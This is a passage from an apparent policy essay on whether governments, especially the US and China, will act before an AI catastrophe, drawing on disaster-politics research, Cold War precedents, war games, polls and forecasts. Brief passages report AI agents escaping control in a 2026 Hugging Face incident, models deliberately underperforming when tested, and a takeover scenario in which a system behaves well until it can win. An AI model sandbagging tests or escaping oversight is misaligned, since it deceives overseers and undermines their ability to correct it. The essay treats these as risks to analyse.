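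The resemblance is weaker in other respects. The MIRI researchers who want a halt start from a risk of at least 10%, not 1%, although the 10% figure comes from opinion surveys. Governments can end a pause if it turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody could undo the invasion of Iraq. A treaty would also put the same limits on the countries that proposed it. These differences offer no reassurance if governments use military force to impose the limits. A president who ordered a strike on a foreign laboratory because it might be building superintelligence would be acting very much as Cheney recommended, and if the laboratory were Chinese, the strike would be an attack on a country with nuclear weapons.

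Inspectors worked in Iraq until days before the invasion, and Bush would have learned more about its weapons if he had given them a few more months. But a leader who waits to learn whether superintelligence is dangerous might find out only when someone builds it. This difference is the best reason to act on weaker evidence about AI than a government should require before a war. It justifies measures that give researchers more time much better than it justifies an attack, because an attack could start a different catastrophe.

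### Why some disasters change policy

Many people who doubt that leaders will act on a forecast expect them to act after a warning shot. Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at Metropolitan State University of Denver, told the television station Denver7 in September 2026 that people would probably need a much more significant "flashpoint" before they responded. The political scientist Thomas Birkland has studied how such events affect policy. His 1997 book *After Disaster* defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time.

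Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that policy change after a disaster depended on the politics around it as well as the damage. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 helped end a deadlock of more than a decade in Congress, which passed a new law on oil pollution the next year. A community of scientists and engineers was ready to press for better preparation for earthquakes, while preparation for hurricanes had less organised support. In later work he warned that governments often change policy after a disaster without learning much about its causes.

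The explosion of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, for example, got American leaders to pay attention to aviation security, but mostly to the wrong part of it. A commission under Vice President Al Gore reviewed the threats to airliners. According to the 9/11 Commission, the review concentrated on bombs and did not mention suicide hijackings, although it did criticise the lax screening of passengers. Investigators eventually concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had probably caused the explosion.

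The attacks of 2001 fit Birkland's definition almost perfectly. They happened in a single morning, on live television, and the public soon had a human enemy to blame. An AI disaster might be much less clear-cut. Companies could lose control gradually as they handed more decisions to AI systems, and there might be no one day when everyone realised what had happened. Nobody could deter or punish the software, and the company that built it might say the solution was better software.

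Bush was also responding to an attack that had already happened. To agree a treaty against superintelligence, leaders would have to make sacrifices before the harm occurred, without a death toll to point to, so the years before 9/11 are a better comparison. Al-Qaeda's bombs killed more than 200 people at two American embassies in Africa in 1998 and 17 sailors on the USS Cole in 2000. These attacks were warning shots. The United States fired missiles at al-Qaeda camps after the embassy attacks, but the 9/11 Commission judged that its effort against Serbia in the late 1990s was orders of magnitude larger than its effort against al-Qaeda.

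Governments have sometimes responded to technological shocks that, unlike 9/11, killed nobody. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) describes a program that a graduate student released in 1988. It stopped about a tenth of the early internet within a day and led to the creation of the first Computer Emergency Response Team. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first genetically edited babies, and China later made the practice a crime. But the emergency team cost little, and China could ban a widely condemned experiment without falling behind a rival.

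A shock can also speed up a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the United States spent more on missiles, science and education. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, told the House Intelligence Committee in 2026 that AI presented a challenge like the one before 9/11, because technology was outpacing institutions and private companies held the most important information. He also urged the United States to keep its lead in AI and do everything it could to deny China the same capabilities.

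### The response to the incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face had several features of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, and it revealed a danger much greater than the damage it did. CNAS called it a warning shot within a week of OpenAI's disclosure and had proposals ready. It wanted governments to require companies to report such incidents, to oversee powerful models that companies use only internally, and to spend more on testing. The British centre for testing AI had a budget of about $88 million a year, almost nine times that of the American one.

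*AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), published on the Democratic congressman's website, compared the agents' conduct to a felony. But *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (The National Interest, August 2026) said that "barely anyone treated it as a scandal". By mid-September, Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* found almost no substantive response from the American government. When a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said he had none and that his concern was what would happen if America did not win.

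Some of the measures under discussion predated the July attack. In June, a Republican congressman had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents. Trump had also already signed an order asking companies to submit new models for government review before release, as Easterly (2026) noted in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I*. These measures show that some politicians were willing to act, at least modestly, before a shock.

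At the end of August, the House Intelligence Committee included "Address 'Black Swan' Risks Posed by AI Advancement" among its main recommendations, using a term for events so unusual that people fail to expect them. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* points out that most of the passages on AI concern terrorists, and that the committee calls for spy agencies to adopt AI faster but offers no specific measure against an AI disaster. Terrorists who used AI would be human enemies with a plan, so the lessons of 9/11 apply fairly well to them, but much less well to a loss of control over AI.

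The incident seems to have affected the industry more than the government. Over the following weeks, more than 1,300 employees called for ways to slow AI research, Coxon resigned, and Amodei asked for a slower pace. The incident was not the only reason for any of these, since AI was also improving quickly. This difference between industry and government is what one would expect from Birkland's work when a shock does little visible harm. People who already understood the danger took the incident as confirmation, while most voters had lost nothing and had no reason to demand action. Sanger and Volz were writing before Xi's visit to Washington later that month, so their verdict does not cover what the two leaders did there.

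### A disaster with nobody left to learn from it

Waiting for a bigger warning shot is dangerous because people might not recover from the first real disaster. The United States survived 9/11 with its government, army and economy intact, and could hold an inquiry. If an AI system took control of the institutions people would need to stop it, they might never get a second chance. In some versions of the argument, there would be no smaller failure first, because a capable system would behave well until it could win. CNAS notes that some current models deliberately underperform when they detect a test.

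The incidents of 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of this objection. Current systems already misbehave in ways that people notice, and they are not yet powerful enough to take over, so further survivable failures seem likely. It is much less certain that a failure large enough to frighten presidents would also be small enough to survive. Waiting for a warning shot is a reliable strategy only if such a failure is likely to come before an irreversible disaster and leaders are then likely to agree on effective limits in time. If the chances were 70% and 50%, to use invented figures, the strategy would succeed only 35% of the time.

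The second figure depends partly on how long the response takes. Governments passed Resolution 1373 in 17 days because it required few new systems at first. Other measures took much longer, even after thousands of deaths. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission wanted the United States to finish, as quickly as possible, a system for checking the fingerprints or photographs of foreigners entering and leaving the country. In 2026 the House Intelligence Committee reported that the checks on people leaving were still incomplete. An AI treaty would need registries and inspections at least as complicated, and a rival would have to accept them.

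## What studies of leaders say about distant disasters

If waiting for a disaster is too risky, leaders will have to pay for protection before one strikes. Sceptics think leaders rarely will, and can cite research on which policies win votes and on how much difference an individual leader makes. Most of this research concerns floods, storms and economic growth, so it applies to superintelligence only by analogy.

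### Relief wins votes

The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). The study compared votes in about 3,100 American counties with federal disaster spending there before the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. It compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide swings, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican did not distort the result. When relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in that county. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on the vote.

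Healy and Malhotra also estimated the return on preparedness spending. When a county had received 1% more of this spending over the previous two election cycles, it suffered about 0.105% less damage. Nationally, an extra 1% would have cost $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million of damage in one four-year cycle, or about $7 for every dollar spent. Because flood defences last longer than four years, Healy and Malhotra then added the later savings, adjusted for interest and wear, which raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar.

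That figure is uncertain. The margin of error on the damage estimate alone gives a range of about $3 to $27, and the projects the government funded may have been better than the ones it passed over. But even $3 would have been a good return, and the government was spending $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour.

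| Possible explanation | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits arrive after the president has left | Projects started and finished within one term | No reward for these either |
| Voters notice only large projects | Whether a reward appeared above some level of spending | No sign of one |
| Voters remember only the last year | Spending in the year before the election | Much the same as over three years |
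| Voters prefer money paid to them personally | Payments to individuals, separately from shared projects | Voters rewarded only relief paid to individuals |

Relief spending on shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than spending on preparedness did. So voters seem to have been rewarding payments to them personally rather than the timing of the spending. An AI treaty would send voters no money, which suggests that they might not reward a president for one even if the danger were close.

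### Do voters really dislike prevention?

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that researchers have misread these results, because whether spending wins votes doesn't show whether voters wanted it. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also favored prevention.

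They also asked respondents to imagine a governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. Because survey answers commit people to nothing, they also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the 11 disaster-preparedness measures that state legislatures put to them in general elections. That is 82%, compared with 75% for all measures put to voters in this way over a similar period.

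Both sets of findings could be right. Survey respondents read what the governor had done, while real voters see relief on the news and seldom hear about a dam that held. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If that belief is common, politicians neglect prevention partly because they misjudge voters, which is easier to correct than public indifference.

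The ballot measures concerned floods, earthquakes and other familiar dangers, and the most expensive cost $6 billion. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports Short's view that a backlash is unlikely if a proposal isn't wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain the losses it would prevent. Those conditions would be hard to meet for a limit on AI, because opponents who doubted the danger would call the lost economic growth a waste.

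### Reasons for suspicion

Voters may have sensible reasons to distrust a politician who spends heavily on prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model voters who are fully rational but cannot see what motivates a politician. These voters know that their leaders spend too little on preventing disasters, but they re-elect them anyway and would punish a leader who spent more.

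An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that one politician in five is corrupt. Corrupt politicians promote expensive prevention projects 90% of the time because they profit from the contracts. Honest ones do so only when the danger is serious, which is 10% of the time. The chance that a politician who promotes such a project is corrupt is therefore 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. An honest leader who expects voters to reason like this may drop a project that the country needs.

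An experiment in *Who Do You Trust?* supports part of this account. Some players acted as citizens, who could contribute money to prevent a simulated disaster, and others as leaders, who knew the true cost and could exaggerate it. When the rules let leaders profit from excess contributions, citizens trusted them less and gave less. People may therefore be more willing to pay for prevention if the person warning them has nothing to gain from it. Many warnings about AI, however, come from companies that sell it.

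It can also be rational for voters to reward disaster relief. *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues that a disaster gives voters a chance to learn something new about the leader in charge, so even rational voters may change their minds afterwards. Competent relief gives them visible evidence that the leader is competent. But this does little to encourage prevention, because a leader who quietly averted a disaster would have nothing comparable to show voters.

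### Disasters without precedent

All this research concerns disasters that people have seen before. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener thinks we do even worse with catastrophes that are very rare or have never happened. In the tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource because each gains by overusing it, but they can learn from experience to cooperate. Wiener's *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) describes risks for which people never get that experience, and gives three main reasons why societies neglect them.

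- **Unavailability:** people judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, so a danger with no examples seems remote.
- **Mass numbing:** concern does not grow in proportion to the number of people who might die.
- **Underdeterrence:** the threat of a lawsuit or a prison sentence loses much of its force if the disaster would bankrupt the company responsible or destroy the courts.

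Experts usually find the public too worried about vivid dangers such as plane crashes, but Wiener expects experts to be more worried than the public about uncommon dangers. He thinks the best argument for acting early is that people will be unable to learn from experience, not just that they are uncertain. He also warns that a badly chosen precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely, and this applies to AI.

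Governments do not always neglect such risks, however. In the 1990s the American Congress pressed NASA to look for asteroids more than a kilometre wide, though none that large has struck Earth in recorded history. By about 2011 the agency had found more than 90% of those near Earth's orbit. But action was easier in this case because people had watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, astronomers could calculate the orbits, and the search was cheap and put no country at a disadvantage to its rivals.

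If experts see an unprecedented danger before the public does, it matters whether leaders listen to them. The Australian politician Andrew Leigh argues that populists tend to ignore expert warnings because they regard experts as part of a corrupt elite, according to a review from the Independent Institute. That seems plausible for pandemics and climate change, but with AI, populists can direct the same suspicion at technology companies. In 2025, one American politician opposed blocking state AI laws, saying it would mean voting for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines".

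### Foreigners and the unborn

Even if a leader understands the danger and has patient, well-informed voters, most of the people who would benefit from preventing human extinction have no say in the leader's career, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020). Protection from extinction is a public good, meaning that everyone can enjoy it whether or not they paid for it, and economists expect people to provide too little of such goods. Because its benefits extend to the whole world and every later generation, each government has a reason to leave the cost to others. Ord gives the example of the body that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, which had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

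The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%. If each government counted only its own citizens, the two would ignore almost four-fifths of the people alive today and everyone born later, even if they decided jointly.

This explains why governments would do too little, but not why they would do almost nothing. American agencies value preventing a death at around $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, reducing the risk of extinction by one chance in a thousand would be worth about $4.4 trillion to the roughly 340 million people in the United States alone. An American government that cared only about its own citizens could therefore justify a very expensive treaty if it believed the treaty would reduce the risk that much. This makes doubts about the danger, and about whether a treaty would work, a bigger obstacle than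 indifference to foreigners.

The public-good problem is also milder when a few countries dominate. If a hundred countries had to contribute equally, each could hope that the others would manage without it. The United States and China can't hope for that with AI, because neither country can expect a limit to work unless it joins.

### Leaders who do not need votes

Xi Jinping does not face voters like those Healy and Malhotra studied. In principle, a leader who expects to stay in power for decades can take on projects that a president with a four-year term would avoid. China has been planting a belt of trees across its north since 1978 to hold back the desert, and plans to continue until 2050.

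But an autocrat still has to satisfy the officials and generals who could remove him, and his subordinates have strong reasons to hide bad news. During China's famine of 1959 to 1961, local officials reported huge imaginary harvests, and the government went on exporting grain while tens of millions of people starved. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had suffered a major famine. Research cited by Healy and Malhotra found that politicians in India responded more vigorously to crises where the media were more active, which is some statistical evidence for the role of the press.

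A free press would help less with a danger that exists only in forecasts than with a famine, which journalists can photograph. The evidence shows only that autocrats' failures have different causes, not that autocrats are better at preventing unprecedented disasters. An American president might ignore a warning because acting on it wins no votes, while a Chinese leader might never receive it.

### Do individuals make a difference?

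People who hope a summit will help assume that it matters who is in charge. Anecdotes about great leaders are weak evidence for this, because a leader's record is hard to separate from luck. Leaders also tend to lose power when the economy is weak, so comparing growth before and after a change of government can confuse cause and effect.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the economy has little influence on when such deaths occur. Their data covered 1,108 leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because an assassination may be a response to conditions in the country. They had the growth data they needed for 57 of the remaining 77.

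For each death, they subtracted average growth in the years before it from average growth in the years after. Growth goes up and down anyway, so they had to check whether these changes were unusually large. If annual growth varies at random with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of T years has a variance of

2σ²/T.

For example, when σ is 4 percentage points and T is five years, the standard deviation of the difference is about 2.5 points even if leaders have no effect. Jones and Olken also ranked each change against the changes at other times in the same country. This test needs no assumptions about how growth behaves.

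One study concluded that leaders matter a lot for economic growth. A leader one standard deviation better than another, roughly the gap between an average leader and one in the top sixth, adds an estimated 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. After ten years, that would make a country about 16% richer than it would otherwise have been. The effect appeared in autocracies, especially those with few checks on the leader's power, but not in democracies.

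Later work gives stronger support for the finding that leaders matter than for the finding that they matter more outside democracies. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a different test and also found that political leaders matter, particularly outside democracies. (They found little evidence that chief executives affect company performance, though sports coaches clearly affect their teams.) But the economists William Easterly and Steven Pennings found that leaders of non-democratic countries were no more likely than leaders of democracies to have a statistically significant effect on growth. They also found that many of the leaders who did have one were surprises, so reputation is a poor guide to which leaders affected growth.

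Growth is also very different from arms control. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars or civil wars after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that they could have missed a real effect. Some individual cases suggest that there is one. Truce talks in Korea had been stuck for more than a year when Stalin died in March 1953. His successors wanted to end the war, and the two sides signed an armistice that July, although exhaustion and American pressure also contributed.

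The weak result for democracies may not apply to treaties either. American presidents need Congress to change taxes, but they have left several arms agreements without its approval. The American side of an AI deal may therefore depend on one person almost as much as the Chinese side does.

If individuals matter this much, good relations between Trump and Xi could help produce a deal, but a deal that relied on those relations would be fragile. Their successors might be more cautious about AI or much less so, and neither man can choose the other's. Reagan and Gorbachev got on well, but their missile treaty outlasted both their careers because it had inspectors, legal force and officials whose job was to carry it out. No inspectors checked Gorbachev's informal promise in 1991 to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons, and the United States later complained that Russia had not fully kept it. Two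 leaders who like each other should therefore put their agreement in writing while both are still in office.

### When leaders acted early

Those who think leaders can act on distant risks can point to cases in which rival governments supported long projects with few immediate rewards. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. President Lyndon Johnson backed the campaign in 1965, and an American epidemiologist, D. A. Henderson, ran the World Health Organization's intensified programme from 1967. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, almost 20 years after Zhdanov's proposal. By then the Soviet Union had changed leaders once and the United States five times.

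The smallpox campaign is good evidence that rivals can keep cooperating on a public good when their leaders change. It is weaker evidence about unprecedented dangers, because smallpox had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone, and every government knew what it was fighting. Rich countries also saved money once they could stop vaccinating their own people. The campaign didn't require anyone to give up a weapon, either. According to Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons network, Moscow kept tons of smallpox virus for military use after helping to eradicate the disease.

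The Nunn-Lugar programme is closer to what an AI deal would need, because it was meant to prevent something that had never happened. As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, US senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, feared that its nuclear weapons would end up in the wrong hands. Congress let the government spend up to $400 million of the defence budget on helping a former enemy secure and destroy those weapons. Over the next two decades the programme helped to deactivate more than 7,000 warheads, and by the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear warheads left.

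That is an impressive record for a policy that offered American voters so little, but the threat was easy to explain, the weapons already existed, and the countries receiving the money badly needed it. Two senators wrote the law and George H. W. Bush's government was lukewarm about it, so presidents were not the main force behind the policy. Russia let the original agreement expire in 2013, when it no longer needed the money and relations had cooled.

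Some of today's politicians say they take the danger from AI seriously. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes more than a dozen such statements, including several from the summer of 2025 by members of both American parties. One politician suggested that the country that wins the race might just be the first to lose control. According to the website, most people who understand the threat take it seriously, so the main task is to explain it. The statements are evidence that politicians are aware of the danger, but most of the speakers gave up nothing by making them. Johnson's funding of smallpox eradication is much better evidence that a leader took a problem seriously.

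Another reply is that AI may not be a distant disaster. If superintelligence is a year or two away, Trump and Xi would suffer the consequences themselves, so they would have a reason to prevent a disaster even if voters didn't reward them for it. This argument is strong if the earliest forecasts are right. But if every date in the AI Futures Project's range of one to ten years were equally likely, superintelligence would have only about a 15% chance of arriving before Trump left office in January 2029.

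A short deadline would not remove the other obstacles either. The voters Healy and Malhotra studied ignored preparedness even when the government finished the work within one presidential term. A leader who expects superintelligence soon may also become more eager to win the race, particularly if that leader trusts the country's own developers. The reply works best for a leader who already believes that losing control is likely, and few leaders have acted as if they believe this.

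### What sceptics would rely on instead

People who have given up on presidents and prime ministers suggest several other ways to manage the risk. Most of these would reduce how often a leader has to make the right decision, but all would still need governments.

The most developed idea is to have standing institutions, whose officials have a permanent duty to look for rare catastrophes and do not have to wait for a leader to become interested. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposes adding advice on catastrophic and existential risks to Circular A-4, the White House's guide to weighing the costs and benefits of policy. Phillips-Robins also drafted wording for an executive order that would require agencies to report on such risks. These changes would cost little and would make the danger harder to overlook, but a president could easily reverse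 them. Joe Biden's government revised Circular A-4 in 2023, and Trump revoked the revision within two weeks of returning to office in 2025. A law would last longer, but Congress would have to pass it.

With an automatic trigger, governments go further and decide the response in advance. Two governments could agree, for example, to stop training whenever a model passed a certain test and restart only if both consented. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a similar mechanism. If a member of the deal complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a Russian or Chinese veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept the result.

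Governments can also weaken or remove a trigger when they dislike its effects. In 1985 Congress passed a law that would cut spending automatically if the deficit exceeded fixed targets. It relaxed the targets two years later and replaced the system in 1990. A trigger helps most when a government is delaying or undecided, and much less when it has decided it no longer wants the limit.

Agreements between companies could start sooner than a treaty. Firms that make DNA to order are an encouraging example, since many voluntarily check whether customers are ordering parts of dangerous viruses. In 2009 they formed a consortium whose members account for most of the market. But someone with bad intentions can still buy from a company outside the consortium, and only governments can make screening compulsory. AI companies would be much more tempted to stay outside such an agreement, because a DNA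 firm loses a few orders by being careful, while an AI company might fall behind the leading developers. AI companies would also need governments to exempt them from competition law and to deal with developers abroad.

Smaller countries could form a coalition without waiting for the United States and China. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined, and it has not reduced their arsenals. Smaller countries have more leverage over AI, since the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply machines, chips or materials that leading developers cannot easily replace. Together, they could slow both great powers. But all four depend on the United States for their security, so they would be unlikely to do so against American wishes. A coalition would also rely on several other national leaders in place of the two, and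 they have voters and rivals of their own.

Scientists can sometimes talk when their governments cannot. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. American officials had long said that Moscow would never accept such monitoring. Chinese and Western researchers have held similar talks about AI since 2023, through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several things that no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval. These contacts can settle technical questions before negotiators need the answers. But the American seismologists could set up their instruments only because Gorbachev's government let them in, and foreign scientists would need similar permission to monitor a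 Chinese or American data centre.

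## What exercises, surveys and forecasts suggest

No government has yet signed a limit on superintelligence, so nobody can study how leaders respond when a rival proposes one. Researchers rely instead on role-playing games, opinion polls and forecasts. The polls are the best evidence of the three, and they clearly show that most Americans want AI companies to slow down. They reveal much less about whether Americans would accept a deal with China.

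### Acting out the crisis

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about an AI race, some players act as the American and Chinese governments and others run AI companies. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years reported that players repeatedly reached international agreements, which were often hard to maintain. They also found that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and that an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. The games they saw end well almost always involved coordination between players who started with strong reasons to compete.

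This is weak evidence that rivals can reach a deal. As with the formal models, the designers' assumptions largely determine whether cooperation is worthwhile. The patterns also come from the facilitators' experience, which is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

RAND has run more exercises, but their players represent only the United States. They act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise an American president in a crisis, and have to recommend a response. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. Each run lasted two hours and brought together policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry. He counted more than 1,400 player-hours in total, or roughly 13 players a run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

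*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that every scenario combines an acute crisis with a sign that a much larger change is coming. Because nobody plays China, the exercises cannot show whether two governments would cooperate. They are more useful for showing what American experts think their own government lacks. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the spread of AI capabilities, improving early warning of biological threats and doing more intelligence work, all of which the United States could begin alone.

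Cold War games give some idea of what role-play reveals about real leaders. In September 1964 senior American officials, including the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, took part in a game about Vietnam called Sigma II. In the game, bombing failed to make North Vietnam give in, and the American side was drawn into a ground war. The game apparently had no effect on policy. Six months later the government began a real bombing campaign, with much the same result as the game had predicted.

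The 1983 war game Proud Prophet seems to have had more effect. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, secretly took part, and the game ended in all-out nuclear war. Paul Bracken, a political scientist who was involved, says officials then dropped several ideas about how to fight a limited nuclear war. This suggests that a game can teach leaders something if they play it themselves and are willing to learn. Games are less useful for predicting what leaders would choose in a real crisis, because players know that nobody will die. People who volunteer for an AI exercise have also probably thought about AI more than most presidents have.

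### What Americans want

In an Associated Press-NORC poll in the autumn of 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats said it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Roughly 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

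CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults it surveyed in mid-September wanted AI development to stop altogether. A Quinnipiac University poll from about the same time offered more choices. The Egyptian news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 30% wanted developers of powerful AI to pause until someone could assess its safety, 47% wanted them to slow down, 14% would keep the present pace and 5% would speed up. Campaigners for restraint and their opponents could both cite this poll truthfully, since 77% wanted a pause or a slowdown but fewer than a third wanted a pause.

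Support for stopping also depends on which alternatives a survey offers. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows this most clearly. Its June survey made 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies. The table compares its results with two polls from 2025. The polling company Verasight ran one and published the full question in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025). The other surveyed 2,000 adults and is described in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Its 64% figure appears in PulseAugur's *US adults favor strong AI regulation, pause on superhuman systems*, a machine-written summary.

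| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | No AI at or beyond human level until it is proven safe and controllable | 64% in favour |
| Verasight, 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% in favour, 16% against |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show that they control it | 82% in favour, 8% against |
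| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | Ban 21%, standards 66% |

The same people answered the last three questions, so if 82% would hold back smarter-than-human AI and 66% preferred standards to a ban, at least 48% must have taken both positions. The two can be consistent, because the standards in the question had to stop AI from evading human control, while the ban would have applied to anything more powerful than the systems of June 2026. These voters seem closer to Miotti's narrow ban than to the MIRI draft.

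The highest figures may be inflated, partly because people tend to agree with sensible-sounding statements. Verasight began its question with "Some experts have proposed" and did not mention that other experts disagree. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach, recruited its respondents from online panels that anyone can join. The Future of Life Institute had a direct interest in its result because it also organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in", as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* discloses. But AP-NORC and Quinnipiac, which do not campaign on AI, also found large majorities worried about its pace or dangers.

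### When the question mentions China

Early polls suggested that American voters were not much persuaded by the argument for racing China to build powerful AI. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute and the polling company YouGov asked 1,118 Americans five different questions about the argument "better us than China", and most rejected it each time, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. A year later, the institute asked 1,040 people how the United States should use its lead in AI. Half would use it to stop any country from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% would build such AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 63% also wanted to ban exports of powerful models to potential adversaries such as China.

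Newer polls look less encouraging for a deal. In a CBS News poll, most respondents said the United States must develop AI faster than China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, although 81% considered safety more important than staying ahead. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half rated competition with China as highly important, a much smaller share than for human control or protecting jobs.

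The questions were different, so these figures do not show that Americans became keener on a race between 2024 and 2026. AP-NORC, for example, counted only people who called competition "extremely" or "very" important. To measure the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to split a sample at random and ask both halves the same question, mentioning China to only one half.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% favour a pause or a slower pace and 69% want to go on competing with China, so at least 46% must hold both views. That is roughly Amodei's position. A president could satisfy these voters with safety rules at home and export controls abroad, without negotiating with Beijing.

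Survey questions about international agreements usually concern something easier than a bargain with China. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults that summer and found majorities in both parties for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating AI standards internationally, which its chart describes as coordination with allies. Respondents favoured this by 55% to 26%, one of the weakest results for any safety measure in the survey. Someone who supports working with Britain or Japan might still object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre.

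There is much less evidence about Chinese opinion. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. It did not ask about an agreement, but one result is relevant to the hope that fear will lead to restraint. People who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support these uses, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One possible reason is that people who find a technology frightening want their own side to have it. The result is a correlation across the whole survey, so it does not establish that reason or show that the pattern holds in China. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise government policy in a survey.

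### The odds of a treaty

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has asked whether the US and China will both sign a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" and, separately, whether both will be parties to such a treaty, which normally also requires ratification. The earlier forecasts come from Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* and *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, and the later ones from its *Forecasting AI Futures*.

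| Outcome | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries sign | January 2025 | 35% | 59% |
| Both countries sign | October 2025 | 26% | 40% |
| Both countries are parties | October 2024 | 20% | 30% |
| Both countries are parties | October 2025 | 16% | 25% |

The forecasts had become more pessimistic on both questions by October 2025. Only about two dozen people answered each question, so a few newcomers could have caused much of the change. The forecasts also predate the Hugging Face attack and the 2026 summits, which may have raised or lowered the odds.

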